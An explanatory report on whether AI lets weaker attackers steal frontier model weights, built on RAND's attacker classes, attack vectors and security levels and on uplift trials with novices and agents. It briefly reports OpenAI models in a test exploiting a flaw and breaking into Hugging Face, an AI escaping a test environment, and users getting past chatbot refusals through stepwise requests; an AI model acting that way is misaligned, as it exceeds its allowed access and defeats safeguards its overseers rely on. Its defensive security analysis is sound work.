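# Does AI let weaker attackers steal frontier model weights?

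## How attackers are ranked and what stealing model weights takes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the finished weights hold the model's abilities. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model on other machines, free of the controls of the company that built it. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight models. The companies with the strongest frontier models (models that match or beat the best of their time) mostly keep their weights secret, so they have to guard them against theft.

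The security that model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides a common vocabulary for describing these attackers. It lists 38 techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each technique. Whether these 2024 estimates still hold depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Much of the debate about uplift concerns AI agents, language models that run tools and commands over many steps towards a goal.

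### Why a copy is worth stealing

Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and research that went into them. A thief avoids those costs but must still pay to run the model, which the same report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to work that out from the weights. Training costs have not fallen since. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts them at hundreds of millions of dollars per frontier model, and warns that a foreign rival who stole one could wipe out years of technological lead.

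A thief can use stolen model weights more directly than an AI company's other valuable secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with research know-how, such as a better training recipe. It describes stolen weights as "immediate, deployable capability", whereas someone who steals a recipe still needs chips, data and good engineers to get anything from it.

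The developer also can't supervise a stolen copy. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and ban users, and it has legal and reputational reasons to do so that a thief lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats stolen weights as carrying the same risks as open-weight models, potentially with none of the mitigations.

Stolen weights may be worth less than all this suggests. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that a model would be worth the $100 million or more a thief might hope to get from a government. If free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer gains only a couple of months. The exception is a model that its developer uses internally and has not released, especially one that speeds up AI research, because it might put the buyer ahead instead of just helping it catch up. If he is right, the best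 target is often the model on the company's training and research systems, not the one behind the public product.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, but neither leak was a break-in. Estimates of who could steal weights therefore rely on expert judgement and on thefts of other things.

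### The steps of a theft

To steal model weights, an attacker has to get in, spread through the network, reach the weights and then get them out. Security people call a single technique an attack vector, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign uses several in sequence.

An attacker can start from any foothold, such as one employee's laptop or a contractor's login. The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass, one of the cases RAND collects, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

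The attacker then spreads from the foothold, collecting accounts with wider permissions. The LastPass intruders installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the employee's password. They used it to open sensitive company material. An attacker trying to steal weights completes this stage by gaining access to a machine or account that can read them.

An attacker may need more than a login to reach the weights. If the company stores them encrypted, the attacker also needs the key, or has to steal the weights while a server is using them. Another option is to find an unguarded copy, such as a backup, a checkpoint left over from training, or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete. Each person with access is also someone an attacker could trick, bribe or impersonate, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed on how few people should have it. Some insisted on a few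 dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

The attacker must then exfiltrate the weights, or move them out of the victim's network, and their size helps the defender. Frontier weights run to terabytes. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. If the defender caps the outgoing connection at one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which leaves much longer to notice the theft. Thieves often compress data first, and fourfold compression would cut the 93 days to 23. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on this approach. It places weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building and have limited outbound bandwidth. Anything bigger has to leave on encrypted physical media under guard. This is awkward for developers who want to train one model across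 several sites, and the standard lists that as an open question. RAND's experts had already disagreed about rate limits in 2024, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

Two techniques avoid most of the chain because they work through the same interface that customers use. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and infers its weights from the answers. In model distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the answers, which produces an imitation of the original model rather than a copy.

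### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by "operational capacity" (OC). Each class has an intuitive name, but RAND defines it by figures, which take precedence where the two conflict.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skill | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
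| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with skills in hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
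| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The classes rank operations, so the same group can fall into different classes. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-effort attack on thousands of companies, and as OC3 when it spends months on one target. The same applies to states. RAND estimates that the most capable ones can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

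Each class can also do everything the classes below it can. The classes mark unevenly spaced points along a continuum. From OC1 to OC2, the budget grows tenfold and the attacker is still one person. From OC2 to OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold, the team grows from one person to ten, and the time spent on the attack grows from weeks to months.

OC3 groups insiders with ransomware gangs, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang and may already have permission to open the files. RAND put the two together because defending against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the defences only partly overlap. OC3 scores are therefore harder to interpret than the others, because a high score may apply to the gang or the researcher.

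### Thirty-eight vectors and their scores

RAND generally listed an attack vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It made exceptions for techniques that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely to work, including several AI-specific ones, and for techniques where several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. The table gives one example from each, with its feasibility score for each of the five attacker classes.

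| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacking software that the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Exploiting a bug in the software that checks permissions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
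| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a poorly guarded extra copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Writing a prompt that makes a model run the attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Getting into a network with no internet connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Getting at an employee's laptop outside the office | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
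| Supply chain attacks (3) | Tampering with outside code that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Getting one's own person hired (candidate placement) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND cites a real case for nearly all of these attacks, though some sound like spy fiction. Attackers dressed as overnight janitors put keyloggers on computers at a London bank. Others got into the American retailer Target by first hacking its heating and ventilation contractor.

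The four vectors in the first category differ mainly in who knows about the flaw. A known flaw is a published vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. Attackers can look it up and scan for it with free toolkits, which is why even OC1 scores 3 in the table's first row. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. RAND quotes market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. An OC1 attacker can't afford one, an OC2 attacker could buy one of the cheapest with its whole budget, and an OC3 group can afford several. The scores for finding and exploiting individual zero-days rise in the same way, at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. A separate vector covers access to zero-days in bulk, which a state can build up by requiring researchers to report flaws to it first. OC3 scores only 2 on that vector. Bulk access is a greater threat because extra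 layers of defence can absorb two zero-days much more reliably than fifty.

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND attached conditions to these probabilities, and the scores are misleading without them.

Each score estimates the chance that one operation by one attacker succeeds against one target. The target is an average technology company with only commonly available security, plus any particular defence that the attack vector consists of beating, such as tamper-resistant hardware. The attacker is the member of the class who is best at the technique. Success means real progress towards the weights, so a step in a longer attack counts, but taking over an employee's machine with no useful permissions does not. The score reflects willingness as well as ability, which partly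 explains why military takeover of a data centre scores only 2 for OC5. Scores describe feasibility at the time of writing, and an asterisk marks seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering (the login trick in the table), password guessing, and all five AI-specific attacks.

The "one operation" condition matters most at the bottom of the scale, where there are many attackers and even a score of 1 is far from "impossible". Suppose a technique gives an amateur a 10 percent chance of success, which earns a score of 1. If ten amateurs try and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The true figure would be lower because their chances are not independent in practice. When a company fixes a vulnerability, none of the ten can use it.

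Multiplying the scores along a chain does not give the odds of a whole theft. The estimate for each vector already includes the attacker's ability to carry out the steps that must come before it, so the product would count the early steps twice.

The scores are expert opinions. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, showed the experts draft scores, collected objections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published figure is a rounded "center of mass" of what they said, and RAND discarded claims that known cases contradicted. Agreement was clearly better for OC1 to OC3 than for the two state classes, so the 2024 baseline is firmest for weaker attackers. Agreement was also better for ordinary hacking than for espionage, physical attacks or supply chains. On the AI-specific vectors,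 the experts mostly agreed that the answers were unknown.

### From scores to security levels

Each attacker class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection needed to stop that class. SL1 is basic hygiene such as multifactor login and regular updates. SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere but leaves insiders out of its threat model. At SL3, the company forces all work with the weights through narrow software interfaces, which makes copying them hard even for staff, and runs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections into hardware, including a limit on how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except in production use, keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers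 have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly the SL3 goal, while others have made no public security commitment.

A protective measure belongs to the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the vector it stops. Tampering with outside code scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it start at SL2. Candidate placement scores 1 up to OC3 and higher for OC4, so defences start at SL4.

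Applied mechanically to the whole table, the rule gives this:

| Class | Vectors scoring above 1 | New at this class | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 | SL1 |
| OC2 | 15 | 5 | SL2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 14 | SL3 |
| OC4 | 37 | 8 | SL4 |
| OC5 | 38 | 1 | SL5 |

Alongside the rule, RAND considered how measures work together and how many back-up layers a system needs, and it settled the final lists through rounds of consultation. The rule still helps identify which score changes would affect the required defences. If a vector's score rises from 3 to 5 for amateurs, the attack has become far more dangerous, but the requirements stay the same because SL1 already had to cover it. If a vector's score rises from 1 to 2 for some class of attacker, every defence against it becomes required at a lower security level, and companies that built to that level have a gap.

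Eight vectors stand out on this test. RAND singles them out as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for states:

- planting a deliberate backdoor in an encryption product or protocol
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions
- defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
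- candidate placement
- organisational leverage, such as an investor who presses the company into giving access

The score table has nine such rows, but the ninth, military takeover, stays at 1 even for OC4, which is presumably why it was left out. The other eight are the obvious ones to watch, because a company that has built its security to SL3 may have no defence against them. Most need trained people on site, laboratory equipment, or influence over a supplier or an investor. Three can be done partly or wholly with code. One is model extraction. Another is getting past electronic locks and cameras, which run on software that an intruder can hack. RAND cites a group of activists who got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada. The third is side-channel attacks, some of which need no special equipment because they pick up traces that other programs leave in the memory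 caches of a shared cloud machine.

The 14 vectors that first become feasible at OC3 deserve as much attention, though the 2024 report does not single them out. They are feasible for a criminal gang but not for a lone professional, and several exploit weaknesses in code: bugs in the software that checks permissions, flaws in encryption and authentication, neglected back-door login systems, and zero-days in bulk. If one person with $10,000 and a few weeks could use any of these, defences that now begin at SL3 would belong in SL2.

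## Why AI might lower the attacker class, and by how much

An attacker class combines several resources, such as people, skill, money and servers, and AI can replace only some of them. A lone OC2 professional with a good AI agent may therefore match an OC3 gang in some respects but fall well short in others. Whether AI lets that attacker steal weights depends on which resource they lacked before.

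### Which inputs AI can replace

RAND's class definitions draw on seven inputs. An exploit, in the fourth row, is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Input | What AI can supply | What the attacker still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Many hours of scanning, reading code and sorting stolen files, in parallel | Someone to set goals and check results |
| Skill | Working knowledge of most published techniques | Unpublished techniques, and the judgement to notice when the agent is wrong |
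| Time | Faster work around the clock | Patience for events outside the attacker's control, such as an employee opening an email |
| Money | Cheap substitutes for some purchases, such as exploits | Payment for the AI, the servers and any bribes |
| Infrastructure | Help with setting up and running servers | Servers that investigators can't easily trace or shut down |
| Prior access | Help with winning access | A staff login or a trusted position |
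| Legal cover | Nothing | Protection from arrest, and the power to intercept communications |

AI changes labour and skill the most. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that most steps of a cyberattack used to need skilled human operators, and that launching one takes only a laptop, whereas building a bioweapon takes a laboratory and controlled material. The laptop point applies to the parts of a weight theft done on a computer, but not to the armed break-ins and planted employees on RAND's list.

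AI could reduce the money an attacker needs, but not eliminate it. An attacker whose agent can find a zero-day pays for computing instead of buying the zero-day, and the computing could cost far less.

Infrastructure is harder to replace than it looks, because an attacker has to keep it hidden as well as set it up. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that could run cyber operations by themselves, lists some of the work involved. The operation needs a robust network of proxies (relays that hide where traffic comes from). It also has to protect its agents from jailbreak attempts and constantly avoid leaving traces.

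*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are an actor's resources, and the gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. AI adds some of the missing rungs, so the same model can make the harm feasible for one attacker and leave another well short, depending on the resources each already had.

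### The attacker-scarcity argument

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, explains why plentiful labour and skill would matter so much. Most defenders rely on what Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". Sophisticated attacks take a lot of time from rare experts, who can therefore pursue only a few targets at once. A 50-person software company with poor security is fairly safe from them because they have more valuable targets. Large companies also benefit, because few groups can keep up an attack on a well-defended network, so defenders can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

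A frontier AI company is too valuable for experts to overlook, so it can hope only for the second kind of protection, that few groups are skilled enough to attack it. AI could weaken that protection by making more groups capable.

AI can lower the class of attacker needed without running a whole attack. If a model can find the flaw and write the exploit, a person can direct the rest. Irregular criticises early evaluations for asking whether a model could complete an intrusion alone, because that hid progress on the difficult steps. In Spell Bound, one of Irregular's test tasks, the model has to work out the mathematics of an unusual digital-signature scheme, find its flaw and forge signatures with limited computing power. Irregular says tasks like this marked the boundary between frontier models and real experts until recently.

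Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar argument in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require the most time, effort or knowledge. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take months of expert research. These requirements limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. The team thought the main cyber risk from frontier AI was that it could sharply reduce these requirements.

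Defenders can use the same AI, but Irregular thinks it saves attackers more. An attacker can concentrate on the weakest point, while a defender has to review every change and investigate every alert.

### Two hypotheses

The ceiling hypothesis is that AI lets weak attackers do things they could not do before. In RAND's terms, this means that on at least one attack vector, a lower attacker class scores 1 without AI and 2 or more with it.

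Under the multiplying hypothesis, AI mainly lets attackers do more of what they could already do, or do it faster or more cheaply. Each class can still use roughly the same attack vectors, and attackers who already have skill, money and infrastructure gain the most.

Rodriguez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift". In March 2025 they concluded that AI was mostly providing throughput uplift, making attackers faster and able to work at larger scale. They had tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly expected that, up to 2027, AI would improve existing techniques and only highly capable states would be able to use its full potential in advanced operations. The Gemini result is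 now out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026, people with no hacking expertise could use AI agents to solve challenges that chatbot users had failed to solve in 2025.

AI companies' safety policies address both raising the ceiling on what an attacker can do and multiplying what attackers can already do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the capability levels at which developers say a model becomes dangerous. Microsoft's threshold refers to meaningful help for "a low- to medium-skilled actor", which is about the ceiling. One of OpenAI's refers to removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which is closer to multiplying. A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the other.

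The hypotheses predict different things:

| Evidence | If AI raises the ceiling | If AI mainly multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with people | Novices with AI complete tasks that novices without it fail, and the gap to experts narrows | Everyone finishes familiar tasks faster, novices still fail the hard ones, and experts gain at least as much |
| Real incidents | Individuals and small groups carry out attacks that once came only from large gangs or states | Established groups hit more victims in less time, using techniques they already had |

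Trials and real incidents are both imperfect evidence. If an agent can do a trial's whole task alone, novices and experts will get the same result, and the trial can't show how much expertise matters in the parts of an attack it left out. Many real incidents stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers, who may well be the weaker ones.

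Both hypotheses can hold at once. AI might let a lone professional obtain zero-days but do nothing to help that person plant an employee. On the same vector, AI might make an attack barely feasible for a weak attacker while helping a state far more. The weak attacker's gain would change what a company at SL1 or SL2 has to defend against, and the state's gain would make defense harder for companies at SL4 and SL5.

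In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine attack models, ranging from phishing by OC1 amateurs to espionage by OC5 states, and estimated how AI would change each one. They found no consistent pattern favouring weak or strong attackers, though the amateur phishers gained the most from the AI of late 2025. They also looked for "target uplift", where an attacker moves on to bigger and better-defended victims, which is the effect that matters most for weight theft. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware gangs and mixed results for OC4 attacks on infrastructure.

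These results are weak evidence, and Murray and colleagues call them illustrative. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts gave the estimates for the rest. For the one model that both estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large.

### Illustration 1: buying a gang's labour

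This example and the next two use invented or simplified numbers to show how the arithmetic works. The numbers are not estimates for any real company.

Suppose RAND's "several weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, "several months" means three 160-hour months, and a working year has 1,800 hours. One person in OC2 then puts in 120 hours, ten people in OC3 put in 4,800, and 100 people in OC4 put in 180,000. Each step up is roughly a fortyfold increase.

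An OC2 attacker would need 4,680 more hours of work to match an OC3 gang. If the attacker spends the whole $10,000 budget on AI, it can pay up to $2.14 for each hour of useful work. An OC3 gang needs 175,200 more hours to match an OC4 operation, and with $1 million it can pay up to $5.71 per hour. Calendar time is not an obstacle, because nine or ten agents working nonstop at human speed could do 4,680 hours of work in three weeks.

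Those prices seem achievable, since Sperisen and colleagues spent under $20 on AI to solve their whole set of challenges. But only part of an agent's running time is useful work. If one hour in ten is useful, the OC2 attacker can afford only 21 cents per hour of running time.

Supervision may be a tighter limit than money. The OC2 attacker has 120 hours to oversee 4,680 hours of agent work, or about a minute and a half per hour of agent work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a campaign in which an agent regularly claimed access it didn't have and treated public information as a discovery. People had to check whether stolen logins worked, which slowed the campaign. A lone attacker would have to do all the checking personally.

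So a lone professional could plausibly buy roughly as many hours of labour as a gang has, but not its infrastructure or its ten experienced people. The gap between the gang and an OC4 state operation is harder to close, because the state also has legal cover and can intercept communications. If "several days" means three eight-hour days, labour rises only from 24 hours to 120 between OC1 and OC2, and most of that gap is skill. Closing it depends much more on how good the agent is than on its price.

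### Illustration 2: trying again

Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of working, and cheap AI lets the attacker try it 20 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. On RAND's scale, that would raise the attacker's score from 1 to 4 if all the tries fit into a single operation. So AI can raise the ceiling on what an attacker is likely to achieve by multiplying attempts, even if the attacker is no more skilled than before.

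But the tries are unlikely to be independent, because they are all against the same target. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the company has the weakness the attack needs. If it does, each try works half the time, and if it doesn't, no try works. A single try still has a 5 percent chance, but 20 tries now have only about a 10 percent chance, because nine times out of ten the company doesn't have the weakness. The score stays at 1. An agent that repeats one idea 20 times will have a chance close to this 10 percent, while one that tries 20 different ideas will be closer to the 64 percent.

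Detection also lowers the total chance of success. Suppose tries are still independent, but each failure has a 10 percent chance of alerting the defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. The chance of success over 20 tries falls to about 33 percent, and unlimited tries would raise it only to 34 percent. In Murray and colleagues' models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest source of change. The simulated experts' reasons included the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

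### Illustration 3: a chain with one hard link

Suppose a theft has four links: getting in, spreading, reaching the weights, and sending them out over a tightly limited connection. The first three each have a 0.2 chance of success, and the last has a 0.02 chance. Each figure is the chance of success once the attacker has passed the earlier links, as in Murray and colleagues' attack chains, so the figures can be multiplied, unlike RAND's scores. The chance of a complete theft is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.016 percent (one in 6,250).

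If AI raises the probability of each of the first three links to 0.9, the overall chance of success becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 1.5 percent. That is 91 times higher than before, but the theft still fails more than 98 times in 100. Even if AI made the first three links certain, the overall chance could not exceed 2 percent. With the first three links at 0.9, raising the last link to 0.2 would increase the overall chance to almost 15 percent.

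A large gain in hacking skill can therefore leave a well-defended company fairly safe if at least one step of the attack doesn't depend on that skill. But the 2 percent cap applies to a single operation. Twenty independent operations at 1.5 percent each would have about a 25 percent chance of at least one success. If they all targeted one company, they would face the same limited connection, so the real chance would probably be lower.

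### Objections and replies

People who study real cyber operations have several reasons to doubt that AI will make weak attackers much more capable. One is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, notes that more than 40 states have set up military cyber commands, and argues that few people appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. Smeets breaks the task into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. AI most obviously helps with exploits and tools, and those may not be what attackers lack. Attackers often use stolen logins instead of exploits. The blogger arunninghacker, in *Exploits Were Never the Point*, collects industry figures that put exploits behind roughly 20 percent of breaches. In another data set, exploits account for a third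 of initial break-ins but only 0.2 percent of movement inside a network.

These figures come from ordinary victims, many of whom are easier to break into with a stolen password than with an exploit. A company with strong login security may force attackers back to exploits. AI agents can also use stolen logins, and an attacker who relies on agents has fewer people to recruit, pay and trust. The best evidence that models have enough tacit knowledge for a real attack comes from July 2026. CSIS recounts that OpenAI models, during an internal test, exploited an unknown flaw, gained wider permissions, moved between systems and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS also observes that AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check. It is much easier to check whether a break-in worked than whether a model has correctly guessed how a suspicious security team will react.

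Another objection is that AI helps attackers less when they need stealth. A Lawfare essay, which summarises its author's article in *International Security*, argues that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, so defenders have more to gain from automation. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, by the same author for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, says that AI is good at detection but struggles with deception and creativity. The claim about creativity is now less convincing, because AI has found an unknown flaw and an unplanned way out of a test environment, which takes some creativity. The claim about deception is harder to dismiss. Sperisen and colleagues stress that hacking challenges leave out active defenders, so an agent can do well on them without having to hide.

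How much stealth a thief needs depends on the target. A weight thief only has to stay hidden until the copy is out, whereas a spy may want to stay hidden for years. If the company limits its outgoing connection so tightly that copying takes months, an attacker who is fast but not stealthy will probably fail. Attackers can also go unnoticed when there are too many alerts to check, and Irregular expects large numbers of AI-driven attacks to overwhelm the analysts who sort through them.

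Target selection is a problem for the scarcity argument. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents can be profitable with very low success rates, because they can attack thousands of victims at almost no extra cost. But they assume an attacker who wants to make the most money and doesn't care which victims it comes from. Someone trying to steal frontier weights has only a handful of possible targets and can't simply move on to an easier one. The argument still works for the first steps of an attack, because a single AI company has many employees, contractors and suppliers, and the thief needs only one of them to make a mistake. It works much less well for the last steps, where every attempt has to get through the same few guarded systems.

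Patience may be the hardest state advantage for weaker attackers to copy. RAND notes that most state-backed intrusion groups go undiscovered for years, and an amateur gives up after days. AI agents make waiting easier because they can check a company's systems every hour for a new flaw or a misplaced copy of the weights. The attacker still has to pay for the agents and keep their servers hidden throughout. States spread these costs over many operations by reusing tools and infrastructure, so another year of waiting costs them little, while a lone attacker has to bear the whole cost for one target.

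## Trials with novices and professionals using AI

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give people the same hacking tasks and let a randomly chosen half use AI. RAND ran a trial like this for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A few months later, RAND gave the same tasks to an AI agent, which solved all of them, including the harder ones that most of the people had failed.

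### RAND's randomised trial

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others were technical users, including a few with some background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden string. The puzzles formed three attack chains and covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants used chatbots that were at or near the frontier in August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

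The chatbots made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so AI could take a novice from a tenth of the way to halfway and the completion rate would still be close to zero. The results for single questions are a bit more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

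On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical users. That suggests weaker attackers gain more, but the trial was too small to settle it. If each of the four groups (novices and technical users, with and without AI) had 40 people, and 50 percent of novices finished the chain with AI against 32 percent without, the 95 percent confidence interval for the novices' gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical users' gain would be even less certain, with a margin of about 30 points either way. These group sizes and rates are invented, but they fit the trial's overall size.

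Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. If AI helped some slow people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the benefit.

The chatbots also had their safeguards on. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

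### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to get around hung processes.

With a chatbot, a person has to run each suggested command, read the output, and work out what to report back. An agent does all of that itself, so a novice has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

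The retest compared an agent with people. It didn't repeat the randomised trial by giving Claude Code to half of a new group of novices. The models were newer, an agent replaced the chatbots, and researchers who already knew the challenges replaced the participants, so the retest can't separate the effects of these changes. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so at least one run didn't start from a clean target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that a half-repaired system may help the next attacker.

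Even so, a novice could probably do the same. The operator only installed the software, typed simple requests and noticed when something got stuck, and chatbots can help with the installation. So AI probably did increase what amateurs can achieve on these particular challenges.

Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already, because an agent can write attack code on demand. That makes amateurs more dangerous to a company with poor patching, but it affects RAND's security levels less than it might seem, because SL1 already covers attacks on unpatched software.

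### Novices gain ability and experts gain speed

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, looked at "script kiddies", people who attack computers with code that others wrote. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the AI's code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which pooled the results task by task, estimated a 59 percent chance that a random novice with the code would outdo a random novice without it, where 50 percent means no effect. Its interval ran from 46 to 72 percent, so it doesn't rule out zero benefit. Overall, the AI's code most likely gave novices a modest benefit.

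The weaker novices gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this gain may be due to chance, since people who do badly in one session tend to do better in the next. Che and colleagues also found that models rarely refused requests presented as a series of harmless-looking steps. The refusals in RAND's trial may therefore reflect how people asked as much as what the models would do.

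For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 31 security experts and 31 technical non-experts from its own staff. Each person worked for an hour with a search engine, then for an hour with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Because everyone got the AI second, anything they learned in the first hour could look like uplift from the AI.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, has much more data and much less control over who gets AI. In its NeuroGrid competition of November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the two groups at different levels of ranking:

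| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only | Speed with AI, relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10 percent | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5 percent | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Further down the table, the advantage in ability shrinks and the advantage in speed grows. This is the pattern to expect if AI lets weak hackers do things they otherwise couldn't and lets strong hackers do more in the same time. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

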